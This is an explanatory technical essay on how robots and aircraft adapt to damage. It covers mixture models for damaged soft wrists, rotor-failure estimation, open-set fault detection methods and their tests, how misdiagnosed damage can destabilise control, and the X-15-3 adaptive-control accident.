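The one-weight model shows why the second objection matters. Suppose a joint is either intact, with a correct weight of 1, or has a reversed wire, with a correct weight of −1. The best single starting weight is 0, and after one update the model still predicts only half of the real movement in either case. With two starting points, at 1 and −1, the robot could compare both with its latest measurements and pick the right one without any update. *Adaptive Prior Selection* (Kaushik et al., 2020) describes a similar method, which learns several starting points and chooses between them before adapting.

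### Mixing models of different damage

A recent method for soft robots also uses several models, but without gradient updates. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) built a flexible wrist from plastic tubes with a lattice cut into their walls. Twisting a tube makes it longer or shorter. The robot can estimate the forces on the wrist by measuring how the wrist has deformed, but the estimate becomes inaccurate when a strut in the lattice breaks.

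The lattice makes damage easy to list. Avtges and colleagues counted 54 places where they could cut a strut or melt struts together, and assumed that a tube with more than three such defects no longer works. That leaves about 26,000 possible damaged states. One network compresses a damage state to three numbers, and a second uses those numbers and the tube's deformation to predict three forces and three torques. The training data came from about six hours of recordings of physical tubes, with no simulator.

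Neither network changes after damage. The robot makes one prediction for each of several representative damage states and looks for the weighted mixture that best matches a few seconds of reference measurements. Suppose the model of an intact tube predicts forces of 10 and 4 newtons at two positions, the model of a cut tube predicts 4 and 4, and the measured forces are 7 and 4. Weights of 0.5 each fit both measurements. If the two models predict 12 and 2 newtons at a third position, the mixture predicts 7.

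Finding the weights takes little computation because it is a least-squares calculation. Avtges and colleagues report that the wrist adapted in under a minute, which cut its prediction loss by 90%, and that it could trace a contour using its own force sensing after cuts, burns and glued repairs. But the method needs a reliable reference, such as a force sensor or a known weight for the robot to lift. It also corrects only the robot's force sensing, not a plan for moving a damaged body, which would have to account for movements that are no longer possible.

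### Losing a rotor in flight

A drone with a failed rotor doesn't have time for half an hour of practice, or even one five-second trial. In a hypothetical 1 kg drone with four rotors, each 15 cm from the centre, each rotor supplies about 2.45 newtons in a hover. If one stops and the others carry on unchanged, the rotor opposite it produces an unbalanced torque of about 0.37 newton-metres. With a moment of inertia of 0.01 kg m², the drone tilts by about 11 degrees in a tenth of a second, 42 degrees in two tenths and more than 90 degrees in three tenths. The planner used by Hu and colleagues makes five decisions a second, so it would have made only one in that time.

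The solution is to correct very little. The designer already knows the drone's mass, shape and equations of motion, so the controller can keep those fixed and estimate only how well each rotor works:

thrust = effectiveness × constant × rotor speed²

Effectiveness runs from 0 to 1, like joint health. The drone's sensors measure its upward acceleration and its angular acceleration about three axes. That gives four equations for four unknown effectiveness values, so the controller can update its estimate with every set of readings, though it has to average several sets to reduce noise. The drone doesn't need to make any special test movements, because its attempts to stay level supply the data.

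Once the estimate for one rotor reaches zero, the controller has to give up control of the drone's heading. Four rotors can independently control height, tilt in two directions, and heading. Three can't control all of these, and heading matters least for staying in the air. The rotor opposite the failed one has to produce almost no thrust on average, or it would tip the drone over. The other two each carry half the weight, double their normal load, so they have to spin about 41% faster.

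Those two rotors turn in the same direction, so their reaction torques on the body add up instead of cancelling. The drone spins faster and faster until air resistance balances the torque. It can still hold its height, and it can travel to a landing place by varying the thrust during each turn so that the average push points the right way. A drone whose motors can't supply twice their normal thrust has to descend.

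A jammed control surface on an aeroplane calls for a slightly different model, because the jam also pushes the aircraft to one side. For roll, the controller can estimate two numbers:

roll acceleration = effectiveness × deflection + constant

Suppose one of the two ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft, jams at an angle. Each degree of deflection now produces a roll acceleration of 1 degree per second squared instead of 2, and the jammed aileron adds a constant 3 degrees per second squared. Deflecting the working aileron to −3 degrees cancels that constant and keeps the wings level. If the working aileron can move 20 degrees either way, 17 degrees remain for rolling in one direction and 23 in the other. The aircraft can no longer roll as fast, but it can still control its heading. The controller needs readings at two or more deflections to separate the loss of effectiveness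 from the constant, and a correction that is too aggressive can destabilise the aircraft.

### Data, computation and unfamiliar movements

These methods differ mainly in how much of the body they allow to change. The controller in the drone example estimates four numbers and needs a fraction of a second of data. Avtges and colleagues fit a few mixture weights in seconds. Hu and colleagues retrain a whole network and need 30 minutes.

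Learning a full model from scratch would take much longer. *Adaptive Prior Selection* notes that the data required typically grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A robot would need about 17 million readings to try every combination of two values for each of twelve joint angles and twelve joint speeds. Real robots need fewer, because most of those combinations never occur in walking. When Hu and colleagues transferred their model to simulated robots with differently mounted legs, they kept the part of the network that processes images and trained the rest on 200,000 steps. A physical robot would need about 14 hours to collect that many steps at the rate of their damage test.

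Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues thought it unrealistic for a walking robot to learn its full dynamics within seconds or minutes on its own computer, and planning with such a model would take even more computation. Recent work on self-models does not clearly overturn that judgement. Hu and colleagues' robot relied on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card to make five decisions a second, a tenth of the rate of Kyon's policy. The faster methods avoid the problem by correcting a small part of a model built in advance.

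Gathering the data is risky because, as Avtges and colleagues point out, a partly broken machine may deteriorate further while it adapts. Half an hour of experimental steps on a broken leg may be acceptable for a light 3D-printed robot, but a 68 kg robot could fall many times in that time.

The corrected model is accurate only near the movements in its data, and planning tends to lead the robot away from them. A planner picks the command with the best predicted result, which favours commands whose results the model overestimates. Suppose 100 commands would all move the robot equally far, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 cm. With the command the planner picks, the robot will move about 5 cm less than predicted on average, and this shortfall grows as the planner compares more commands.

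Hu and colleagues are more optimistic about unfamiliar movements. Their training data came from gaits designed for walking forwards, yet the intact robot also used the model to turn and walk backwards. They conclude that the model can extrapolate somewhat, but also suggest adding an estimate of its confidence.

Disagreement between rival models could be a sign that they are inaccurate. In the 2006 experiment, runs whose models disagreed more also tended to have less accurate models, but the rank correlation was 0.425 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is too weak to rely on alone. Models trained on the same few movements can also agree with each other and all be wrong about other movements. A more cautious planner would also prefer commands close to ones the robot has already tried, carry out one short step at a time, and check the result before planning the next.

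### After a repair

A model that fits a robot's damaged body becomes wrong when a technician repairs the robot. If the robot has learned that its right hind leg is short, its model will predict a veer to the right, and the robot will choose commands that compensate. With a new leg, the same commands will make it veer left. The original model would now be correct, but retraining may have overwritten it, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

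Training on data from before and after the damage doesn't produce an accurate model unless the model also receives some sign of which body it is controlling. For the same command, half the data might show a knee moving 0.5 radians and the other half 0.3 radians. The model with the smallest squared error predicts 0.4, which is wrong for both bodies.

Saving a copy of the original model before retraining takes little storage. The robot can then run both versions on its latest movements and switch to the one with the smaller residual. A meta-learned model can avoid carrying the fault over after a repair if each update starts again from the original weights and uses only recent data. With a half-second window, the data no longer includes the fault half a second after the repaired robot starts moving. If each update instead continues from the previous weights, later updates have to reverse the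 changes made for the fault.

The mixture method of Avtges and colleagues keeps its networks fixed, so later damage cannot erase what they learned. It also treats a repair as another change to fit, which is sensible because a repair often changes the body. Gluing a torn plastic strut changes its physical properties, and a replacement motor may be stronger than the worn one. The saved model of the intact robot is therefore a good first guess after a repair, but the robot still has to check it against new measurements.

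## Telling a known fault from a novel one

A fault classifier compares a robot's recent movement with a list of faults that engineers prepared, and the controller responds to the best match. The classifier always finds a best match, even when the real fault isn't on the list. To cope with novel faults, a robot must also detect when nothing on the list fits.

In closed-set recognition, a system chooses among listed faults. Open-set recognition also lets the system decide that none of them fits. Li, Atoui and Li (2025) define the open-set task in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*. The training data cover the healthy machine and some known faults, while the test data also include faults absent from training. The system has to name the known conditions and reject everything else as unknown.

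A typical neural classifier is closed-set because of the way it produces probabilities. It calculates a score for each condition and converts the scores with the softmax function:

probability of a condition = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all listed conditions)

These probabilities always add up to 1, so they only compare the listed conditions with each other.

Estimators that output numbers instead of names can have the same limit. HealthNet, the network that Zhang and colleagues trained to estimate joint health, limits its output for each joint to between 0 and 1, so a reversed wire still produces health values that look valid. Zhong and colleagues' fault estimator gives each of the twelve leg joints a separate fault probability. It can indicate that every joint looks sound, but it has no output for an unfamiliar kind of fault.

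### What can be new about a fault

A fault can differ from those in training in severity, location, combination with other faults, or kind. A knee at 60% strength is a new severity for a policy trained on knees at 50% and 70%, and two weak knees are a new combination if training weakened only one joint at a time. In the first three cases, the rule that turns a command into movement keeps its form and only its numbers or the affected joints change, whereas a new kind of fault changes the form of the rule.

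Faults that sound alike can behave differently. In *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a 16-jointed robot hand on six kinds of fault: locking, restricted range, dropped commands, reduced gain, delay and a constant offset. Their reduced gain follows a different rule from low joint health. With a joint health of 0.5, a steady command to move 1 radian produces 0.5 radian however long it lasts. With a gain of 0.5, each control step delivers half of the remaining change, so the target that reaches the joint goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Both faults give 0.5 after one step, so the robot can't yet tell them apart.

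Some tests of unseen faults change only the fault's location. In *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer* (2025), a policy for the four-legged A1 robot was trained both with healthy legs and with a limping front right leg. The robot could still walk when two other legs limped, whereas a robot using Rapid Motor Adaptation soon fell in two of three such failures. *CAPABLE* (2026) describes a careful test of this type for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The experimenters exclude one joint from all fault training and then test the policy with a fault in that joint, repeating this for six joints across eight tasks. Such a test can show that a policy transfers what it learned about one joint to another, but the fault still follows the same rule as in training.

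Labels can also make a new severity of a known fault look like a new kind of fault. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) uses bearing data with nine faulty conditions, which combine three types of damage with three sizes. If an experimenter withholds one of the nine labels, the "unknown" fault may be a familiar type of damage at a new size.

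### Confidence when every option is wrong

Suppose a monitor tracks the ratio of a joint's achieved speed to its commanded speed. Each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The monitor models three conditions, with expected ratios of 1.0 for a healthy joint, 0.5 for a weak one, and 0 for a dead one. But the joint has a slipping gear, which gives an average ratio of 0.7.

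For each condition, the monitor adds up a log-likelihood, which measures how well that condition predicts the readings. Apart from a constant that is the same for all three, one reading contributes

−(reading − prediction)² / (2 × 0.1²)

A reading of 0.7 adds −4.5 to the total for healthy and −2 to the total for weak. After ten such readings, the totals are −45 and −20, a difference of 25 natural-log units. If the monitor started with equal probabilities, the odds of weak over healthy are now e²⁵, or about 72 billion to one.

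The table compares this result with two checks on each condition's predictions. For the last column, the monitor divides the error in each of the ten readings by 0.1, squares the results and adds them up.

| Condition | Predicted ratio | Log-likelihood of ten readings at 0.7 | Standard errors between mean and prediction | Expected sum of squared errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | 1.0 | −45 | 9.5 | 100 |
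| Weak | 0.5 | −20 | 6.3 | 50 |
| Dead | 0 | −245 | 22.1 | 500 |

When the assumed condition is correct, the sum of squared errors averages 10 and exceeds 23 in only about one case in a hundred. The sum for "weak" averages 50, so "weak" fits the readings very poorly. The odds of 72 billion to one in favor of "weak" mean only that "healthy" fits much worse.

Collecting more data doesn't help the classifier. After 100 readings with the same mean, it would favour the wrong answer, "weak", by 250 units instead of 25. In about 6% of cases, noise pushes the mean of ten readings above 0.75, halfway between the two predictions, and the classifier outputs "healthy", which is also wrong.

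One remedy is to add a vague condition called "other" to the list. Suppose "other" predicts a steady ratio equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the measured ratio averages 0.7, "other" is favored over "weak" by about 38 million to one. If it averages exactly 0.5, "weak" is favored by about 13 to one, because "weak" predicts that value and "other" spreads its probability over the whole range.

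The designer still has to decide what "other" can include. A reversed wire would give a ratio of −1, outside the range from 0 to 1, so every answer available to the monitor would again be wrong.

### Tests of fit

A monitor can instead test the best match directly and reject it if its predictions are too far off. This absolute fit test needs a prediction for each known condition and the size of the normal noise. If both are accurate, the designer can choose how often the test rejects a correct match. For example, a limit of 23.2 on the sum of ten squared errors rejects 1% of correct matches. The designer can't choose how often the test catches novel faults, because that depends on how different they look from the known conditions.

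The result depends on the assumed noise. If an engineer cautiously set it at 0.25 instead of 0.1, the expected sum for the slipping gear would fall from 50 to 8, and the wrong diagnosis, "weak", would usually pass. But with a strict test and enough data, even a correct diagnosis can fail. If a weak motor gives 0.52 instead of the predicted 0.5, and the noise is 0.1, the average of 400 readings will be about four standard errors from the prediction. A practical test therefore needs to allow for small errors in the model.

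*Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* combines an absolute test with a relative one. The absolute test rejects a sample that lies more than three standard deviations from the nearest known class. The relative test divides the distance to the nearest class by the distance to the second nearest, and rejects the sample if the ratio exceeds 0.3.

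In the gear example, a mean of 0.7 is 0.2 from "weak" and 0.3 from "healthy", a ratio of 0.67, so it fails the relative test. A mean of 0.6 passes the relative test with a ratio of 0.25, but narrowly fails the absolute test because it is 3.2 standard errors from "weak". The relative test's limit of 0.3 came from trial and error in experiments on bearings, so a robot would probably need a different one.

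Neither test can catch a novel fault whose effects closely match those of a known one. If the gear slipped a little more, so that the joint's average ratio was 0.5, the mean would match "weak" exactly. Novel and known faults are even easier to confuse when joint health is estimated on a continuous scale, because a health of 0.7 fits the original slipping gear as well as it fits a motor at 70% strength.

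Changing the load can distinguish the gear fault from a weak motor. Suppose the gear gives a ratio of 0.9 under a light load and 0.5 under a heavy one. From five readings at each load, the monitor would still estimate a health of 0.7, but the expected sum of squared errors would be 49. For a motor that ran at 70% under both loads, it would be 9 rather than 10, because the monitor estimated the health from the same readings. The test therefore works better if the robot has moved in ways that would produce different readings for the two faults.

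### Disagreement between models

Engineers can also train several models on the same known faults and treat differences between their outputs as a sign that a fault may be novel. The outputs should be similar for familiar data, where the training examples constrain the models, and may differ elsewhere. This method needs no examples of novel faults and no explicit noise model. However, it may flag a known fault as novel if the models had too few examples of it, and it may miss a novel fault if the models share a mistaken assumption.

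In the gear example, five networks trained to estimate joint health might all return 0.7 because they learned the same rule from similar data and 0.7 is the best answer that rule allows. Disagreement was also only a weak sign of an inaccurate model in the 2006 experiment on Cornell's four-legged robot.

### Distance from the training data

A third approach, which doesn't require a model of the robot's motion, measures how far new data lie from the training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to compress each stretch of sensor data into features, the list of numbers that it uses to recognise known conditions. Their system then works as follows:

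1. It groups the training examples of each condition into clusters and finds the centre of each cluster.
2. It measures how far each correctly classified example lies from its centre, in units that allow for the cluster's normal spread.
3. It fits a curve to the largest of these distances, to describe how far out a familiar example can plausibly lie.
4. For a new sample, it finds the nearest cluster of the predicted condition and rejects the sample if it lies too far out on that cluster's curve.

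Several clusters are necessary because the same fault can produce different readings in different operating modes. A boundary around a single centre would have to enclose all of the clusters and the empty space between them, where readings from a novel fault might fall. A legged robot could have the same problem, since a weak knee produces different readings when the robot stands and when it trots.

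The curve gives some control over how often the system rejects familiar data, but it cannot be used to predict where novel faults will fall. They may land exactly on a known cluster if the network has discarded the information that would distinguish them.

Suppose an encoder learns to distinguish healthy, weak and dead motors from speed and vibration. If vibration is the same in all three cases, training does not require the encoder to keep it. A gear that slips half the time might then produce strong vibration and a speed ratio of 0.5, and the encoder would map it to the same features as a weak motor. The distance between the two faults' features would be zero, and no later test on those features could tell the faults apart.

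An autoencoder's reconstruction error can partly solve this problem, because it is computed from all the original readings, including the vibration. This works only if the autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar readings badly, which its training doesn't ensure.

### Rejection with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the rejection threshold from recorded examples, without a formula for the noise. It needs a score for how strange a sample looks, a set of familiar examples for calibration, and an acceptable rate of false rejections, α. In *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues applied the method to simulated motor-driven valves for a rocket engine, using an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the score.

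The monitor sorts the scores of the n calibration examples from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, and the monitor rejects any new sample with a higher score. With 199 examples and α at 1%, the threshold is the score at position 198.

The guarantee holds because, if the new sample comes from the same source as the 199 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 positions in the combined ranking. The monitor rejects the sample only if its score is in the top two positions, which has a probability of 1%. This rate requires at least 99 calibration examples, because with fewer, the top position alone would have a probability above 1%.

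This reasoning holds for any score, even a random number. With random scores, the monitor would still reject only 1% of familiar samples, but it would also reject only 1% of novel faults. The guarantee therefore limits false rejections but does not ensure that the monitor will recognise novel faults.

It also depends on exchangeability, meaning the calibration and test samples could be swapped without changing the statistics. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) states this condition for a related method that returns a set of possible faults instead of one. Its tests used bearing data from a single motor load. A robot calibrated on concrete and then sent across gravel would break the condition even if nothing on the robot had failed.

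Basora and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't meet the requirement. Their monitor examines windows of 100 readings, each sharing 90 with the next. They set α at 1%, but when a single rejected window was enough to flag a run, the monitor wrongly flagged 9 of 60 runs with one of the known faults. They eventually set the limit at 100 rejected windows per run.

When a method returns a set of possible faults, an empty set can indicate that none fits. Whether the set is empty in the gear example depends on the score. If the score measures the distance between the mean reading and each condition's prediction, 0.7 is unusual for all three conditions, and the set is empty. If the score is based on the softmax probability, "weak" gets almost all of the probability, so the set contains only "weak", even though 0.7 is unusual for that condition too.

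### Experiments with withheld faults

The fairest way to test these methods is to leave a whole type of fault out of training. Zhong and colleagues did this on a physical robot, the four-legged Go2 with an arm. Training included only weakened joints, but the tests also included locked joints. The results table gives totals across the three heights of the table used in the pick-and-place task.

| Fault in one leg joint | Included in training | Runs without a fall | Runs with the object placed |
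| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% strength | yes | 59 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| No power | yes | 55 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Locked | no | 50 of 60 | 39 of 60 |

The robot coped with most of the locked joints, though less well than with the faults it had trained on. This may be because locked and powerless joints both fail to follow commands, and moving weight away from the damaged leg helps in both cases. A fault that needs a different remedy, such as a reversed wire, would be a harder test.

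At the greatest height, the robot placed the object in only 9 of 20 runs with a locked joint. Zhong and colleagues attribute the drop to their posture module, which limits the robot's upward tilt to keep it from falling. That can explain only some of the 11 failures, because the robot fell in 6 of them. The comparison between faults is also uncertain because the paper's examples show the weakness in a hip, the power loss in a thigh joint and the lock in a knee. The knee was the hardest joint to cope with in their simulations.

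These results measure how well the robot coped, not how often it recognised a fault as new, because the estimator had no way to mark a fault as unfamiliar. Recognition rates for faults withheld from training come from tests on other machinery, so they are only indirect evidence about robots.

Li and colleagues tested their method on a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. They withheld one of three faults at a time, with six pairs of operating modes, and compared their method with six others. On average, all seven methods wrongly rejected 1–2% of samples from known conditions. But the other six mistook more than half of the samples from unknown faults for known conditions, while the new method mistook 1.28%. A method that rarely rejects known conditions can therefore still miss most novel faults.

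The results also varied with the withheld fault. When the loss of one of the plant's feeds was withheld, every method classified at least 91% of all samples correctly. With another fault withheld, the method that rejects samples with a low softmax probability classified between 57% and 93% correctly, depending on the operating modes. A test with only one withheld fault could therefore have made this method look either reliable or nearly useless.

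A smaller experiment used a physical heating and cooling rig with a healthy condition and two kinds of blockage. With the pump blockage withheld from training, rejection by softmax probability classified only 17% of the samples correctly, compared with 99.7% for Li and colleagues' method. Another comparison method, ViM, reached 99.4% on this task but averaged 74% on the simulated chemical plant. Success on one machine is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another, let alone on a walking robot.

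Artificial unknown faults can make the task too easy. Basora and colleagues created 27 by shifting the readings from simulated valve runs, sometimes also flipping them or adding a slow trend. Their monitor caught all 27, but the altered data had such high reconstruction errors that the choice of α made no difference. In the final test, the same system's fault detector missed 34% of the runs with known faults, so known faults were harder to detect than the artificial unknown ones.

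Data from Basora and colleagues also show how often one fault can look like another. Their valve simulation originally included ten types of failure, but they kept only the three that were clearly separable. The other seven overlapped heavily with other failures or with healthy operation. If known faults look this similar, some novel ones will probably be impossible to distinguish with the same sensors.

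An average over known faults also poorly predicts the result for the next one. The sensor corrections by Ziegler and colleagues raised the success rate by 26.6 percentage points when the diagnosis came from earlier recordings. But recalculating the gain many times with random selections from their 20 fault types gave a 95% interval from 11.7 to 41.7 points. They describe the faults as a stress test, not a sample of how often real hardware fails, so even this wide interval applies only to faults like those they chose.

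### Does a robot need to know what broke?

Researchers disagree about whether recognising the fault matters. Cully and colleagues argue that it often doesn't. They say that self-diagnosis is expensive, that it is hard to foresee every type of damage, and that earlier systems failed because the diagnosis was wrong or no prepared plan suited the damage. Intelligent Trial and Error needs neither a diagnosis nor such a plan.

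Their experiments support the claim for gait selection, because the six-legged robot recovered from leg damage using a map built only for an intact body. *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics* offers similar evidence from object-pushing tests of APROL, in which the arm succeeded without the matching repertoire.

A trained policy can also work without a diagnosis. Control engineers distinguish active fault tolerance, which identifies the fault and then adjusts the controller, from passive fault tolerance, which compensates for the fault without outputting a diagnosis. Deng and colleagues describe their robot hand as closest to the passive type. One network keeps producing the commands for a healthy hand, and a second adds limited corrections based on how the joints have responded.

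Deng and colleagues trained a robot hand on six kinds of fault and tested it on the same six. Their approach removes the need for a diagnosis while the robot is working, but engineers still have to anticipate the faults in training. Cully and colleagues make the stronger claim that nobody has to list the faults. Tests of fault-trained policies support that claim only if they include a kind of fault that wasn't in training, as those by Zhong and colleagues did.

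Diagnosis can reveal risks that a performance measure leaves out. Suppose two gaits both reach 0.2 metres per second in a five-second trial, but one relies on a motor that is overheating. Trial and error would rate them equally. A robot that had identified the overheating motor could choose the gait that rests it, or stop. For the same reason, trial and error cannot rule out a dangerous gait before testing it unless the designer adds a separate safety check.

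Diagnosis can also help a robot act before its performance drops. Zhong and colleagues' fault estimator improved survival in simulation, which is good evidence that identifying a listed fault helps. The result doesn't show that diagnosis would help with an unlisted fault, and a confident wrong diagnosis could cause the robot to respond unsafely.

Stopping a robot early may help even when its monitor can't identify the fault. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) tested a robot that worked with a locked joint for a set number of steps before the experimenters removed the fault. The longer the fault had lasted, the less often the robot completed its task afterwards, because it had drifted too far from the situations its policy was trained to handle. A prompt alarm could have limited this drift without identifying the locked joint.

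The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. A robot can find a working gait by trial and error without knowing the cause of the damage. To do this safely, it needs information beyond its walking speed, but it can't identify a novel fault by matching it to a listed one. It needs to recognise that no known fault explains its readings, so that it can restrict its trials or switch to a fallback.

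How reliably the robot must tell novel faults from known ones depends on how much harm an error does. If acting on a wrong diagnosis does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, the robot should stop whenever the probability of a novel fault exceeds 5%. Suppose one fault in ten is novel, and a test classifies 99% of known faults and half of novel ones as known. Then 5.3% of the faults it classifies as known are actually novel, so the robot should stop even when the test classifies the fault as known. If the test misclassified only 1.28% of novel faults, as Li and colleagues' method did on the chemical plant, that share would fall to about 0.14%, and the robot could continue.

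The calculation also depends on how common novel faults are. If only one fault in a hundred were novel, the weaker test would leave a risk of about 0.5%, well below the limit. Tests on faults chosen by researchers cannot measure what share of faults are novel in practice. That would require records of failures in the field, sorted by whether the robot's designers had prepared for them.

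## Acting confidently under an unrecognised fault

A robot that misjudges its own damage usually changes its commands to suit a fault it doesn't have, and the change can do more harm than the real fault would have.

### How a wrong estimate destabilises a healthy joint

Suppose a camera correctly measures a joint's position error, x. In each control step, the joint moves by the command u multiplied by its true health h, so

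next error = x + h × u

The controller compensates for weakness by dividing by its estimate of the joint's health:

u = −0.5 × x / estimated health

For a healthy joint with a correct estimate of 1, each step halves the error. A joint at 60% health with a correct estimate of 0.6 behaves the same way, because the controller sends a larger command to make up for the weakness.

Now suppose the joint is healthy (h = 1), but the robot estimates the joint's health from a faulty encoder that registers only part of each movement. The table shows how an initial error of 1 degree changes. The gain is the size of the command per degree of error.

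| Estimated health | Gain | Error after 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 | −3.4 | 5.1 |

At an estimate of 0.5, the error vanishes in one step, so a moderately wrong diagnosis looks like an improvement. At 0.25, the error flips sign at every step and never dies out, and at 0.2 it grows by half each step. The joint is sound, but it becomes unstable because compensation raises the gain.

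Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5 × (true health / estimated health), so the error shrinks only if the estimate is more than a quarter of the true health. Overestimating health therefore never destabilises this joint. If its true health is 0.2 and the estimate stays at 1, each step still removes 10% of the error, which is stable but may be too slow for a leg that has to catch a falling body.

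On a real joint, the motor's limits eventually stop the error from growing. If the command in the last row can't exceed 2 degrees per step, the error swings between +1 and −1 degree, with the motor at its limit in every step. Engineers call this self-sustaining oscillation a limit cycle. It can overheat the motor or shake the gears apart. More data from the encoder won't end the oscillation, because the encoder under-reports every movement by the same proportion, so its readings remain consistent with the wrong estimate.

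The result is different if the faulty encoder also measures the position error. Suppose it registers a quarter of each movement. The measured error then halves at every step, as the controller predicts, but a joint with a target 10 degrees away moves 40 degrees before stopping. The joint doesn't oscillate, and the robot's own records show nothing wrong even as the arm hits whatever is beside it.

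### Good performance on a deteriorating body

Compensation can also wear out healthy parts without any instability. A motor's heat output rises roughly with the square of its torque. When Kyon holds one leg off the ground, the average load on each of the others rises by a third. If torque rises in proportion, the motors in those legs produce about 78% more heat. That may be justified to spare a broken leg, but after a misdiagnosis the extra heat brings no benefit.

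Training penalises a policy only weakly for straining its motors. Gravina and colleagues gave Kyon's policy up to 2 points per step for moving at the commanded speed, and subtracted small amounts for torque and energy. If all twelve motors went from 30 to 40 newton-metres while turning at 1 radian per second, the two penalties would grow by about 0.15 points in total. Neither penalty accounts for temperature or accumulated wear.

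Overall scores can hide this kind of damage. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* multiplies a gait's scores for speed, straightness, energy use and stability, then takes the fourth root. This penalises a gait that is poor in one respect more than an ordinary average would. Even so, a gait that needs five times as much work per metre as the intact robot's, but matches it in everything else, scores 0.67 (the fourth root of 0.2).

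The 2015 hexapod tests used a simpler score, the distance walked. A robot that flipped over could score zero, the same as one that stood still. Flipping over therefore did not steer Cully and colleagues' search away from similar gaits any more than standing still did. To distinguish the two, the search would need separate records of body tilt and impact force.

Longer tests help, but they still miss faults that appear only after the test ends. The simulated profiles in the persistent-profile paper cover 12 seconds of each gait, so a motor that overheats after five minutes would still pass.

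### Safety limits for a body that no longer exists

Many robots have limits that prevent dangerous movements whatever the policy commands. These limits usually depend on a model of the robot's body, so a hardware fault can invalidate them even though the software hasn't changed.

A robot that walks at 1 metre per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second needs 0.25 metres to stop (speed² / (2 × deceleration)), so a safety program starts braking when the robot comes within 0.25 metres of a person. If a leg fault halves the deceleration, the robot needs 0.5 metres. The program still starts braking at 0.25 metres because it applies the correct formula to the intact robot's deceleration, and the robot reaches the person at about 0.7 metres per second.

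An outdated safety limit can also rule out the safest movement a damaged robot has left. Turrisi and colleagues tested a Go2 with both hind legs switched off, and it could only drag itself along. Grillotti and colleagues trained URSA on an intact robot, with a safety constraint based on a rule that the body must stay upright. A rule like that might count the Go2's dragging as a fall.

### The loss of X-15-3

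The best-documented accident involving an adaptive controller happened to the X-15-3, a rocket-powered research aircraft. Of the three X-15s that flew, it was the only one with an adaptive flight control system, the Honeywell MH-96. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain that the MH-96 adjusted its own gain. It lowered the gain when it detected oscillation in its output at the frequencies where designers expected instability, and raised it otherwise. This kept the gain as high as stability seemed to allow.

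On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 to about 266,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight from recorded data and radio calls:

| Time after launch | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 min 0 s | The motor of a wing-tip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports computer and instrument malfunction lights |
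| 1 min 33 s to 1 min 53 s | He rocks the wings for an experiment, banks further than planned, and the nose begins to drift to the right |
| 2 min 21 s | He reports the loss of the dampers that steady pitch and roll |
| 3 min 18 s | Ground control tells him he is a little high but in good shape |
| 3 min 54 s | He reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
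| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle and drives the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, 26 degrees per second |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

Adams died in the accident. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe it as the only fatal loss of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

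How the fault began is well established. According to NASA (2015), engineers assumed the experiment would be safe at any altitude because it had flown at lower altitudes without trouble. They didn't know that its commercial motor contained a high-voltage part, which arced in thin air. Barshi and colleagues name the failure to require environmental testing as an underlying cause. They also fault the aircraft's design and ground control for not alerting Adams to possible control problems and false data.

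In their account, oscillating control surfaces produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to enter limit cycles at or near its maximum gain. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* lists structural resonance and limits on actuator speed among the problems encountered before the system first flew. The adaptive controller didn't start the accident, but its oscillation prevented recovery from the dive.

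The account of what happened in between relies more on interpretation. The accident board speculated that Adams was prone to a form of spatial disorientation. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They point instead to his workload and to an instrument with two display modes, and suggest that he mistook one mode for the other. Orr, Statler and Barshi (*The X-15 3-65 Accident*, 2014) likewise stress that the equipment failures affected his decisions as well as the aircraft's motion.

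Dydek and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on a simulation. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft then drifted about 15 degrees off heading, spun near its peak altitude and developed a limit cycle, much as the real one had. But they assumed the 80% loss without flight recordings from the crash, and the simulation didn't reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. It shows only that such a loss could have produced many of the events.

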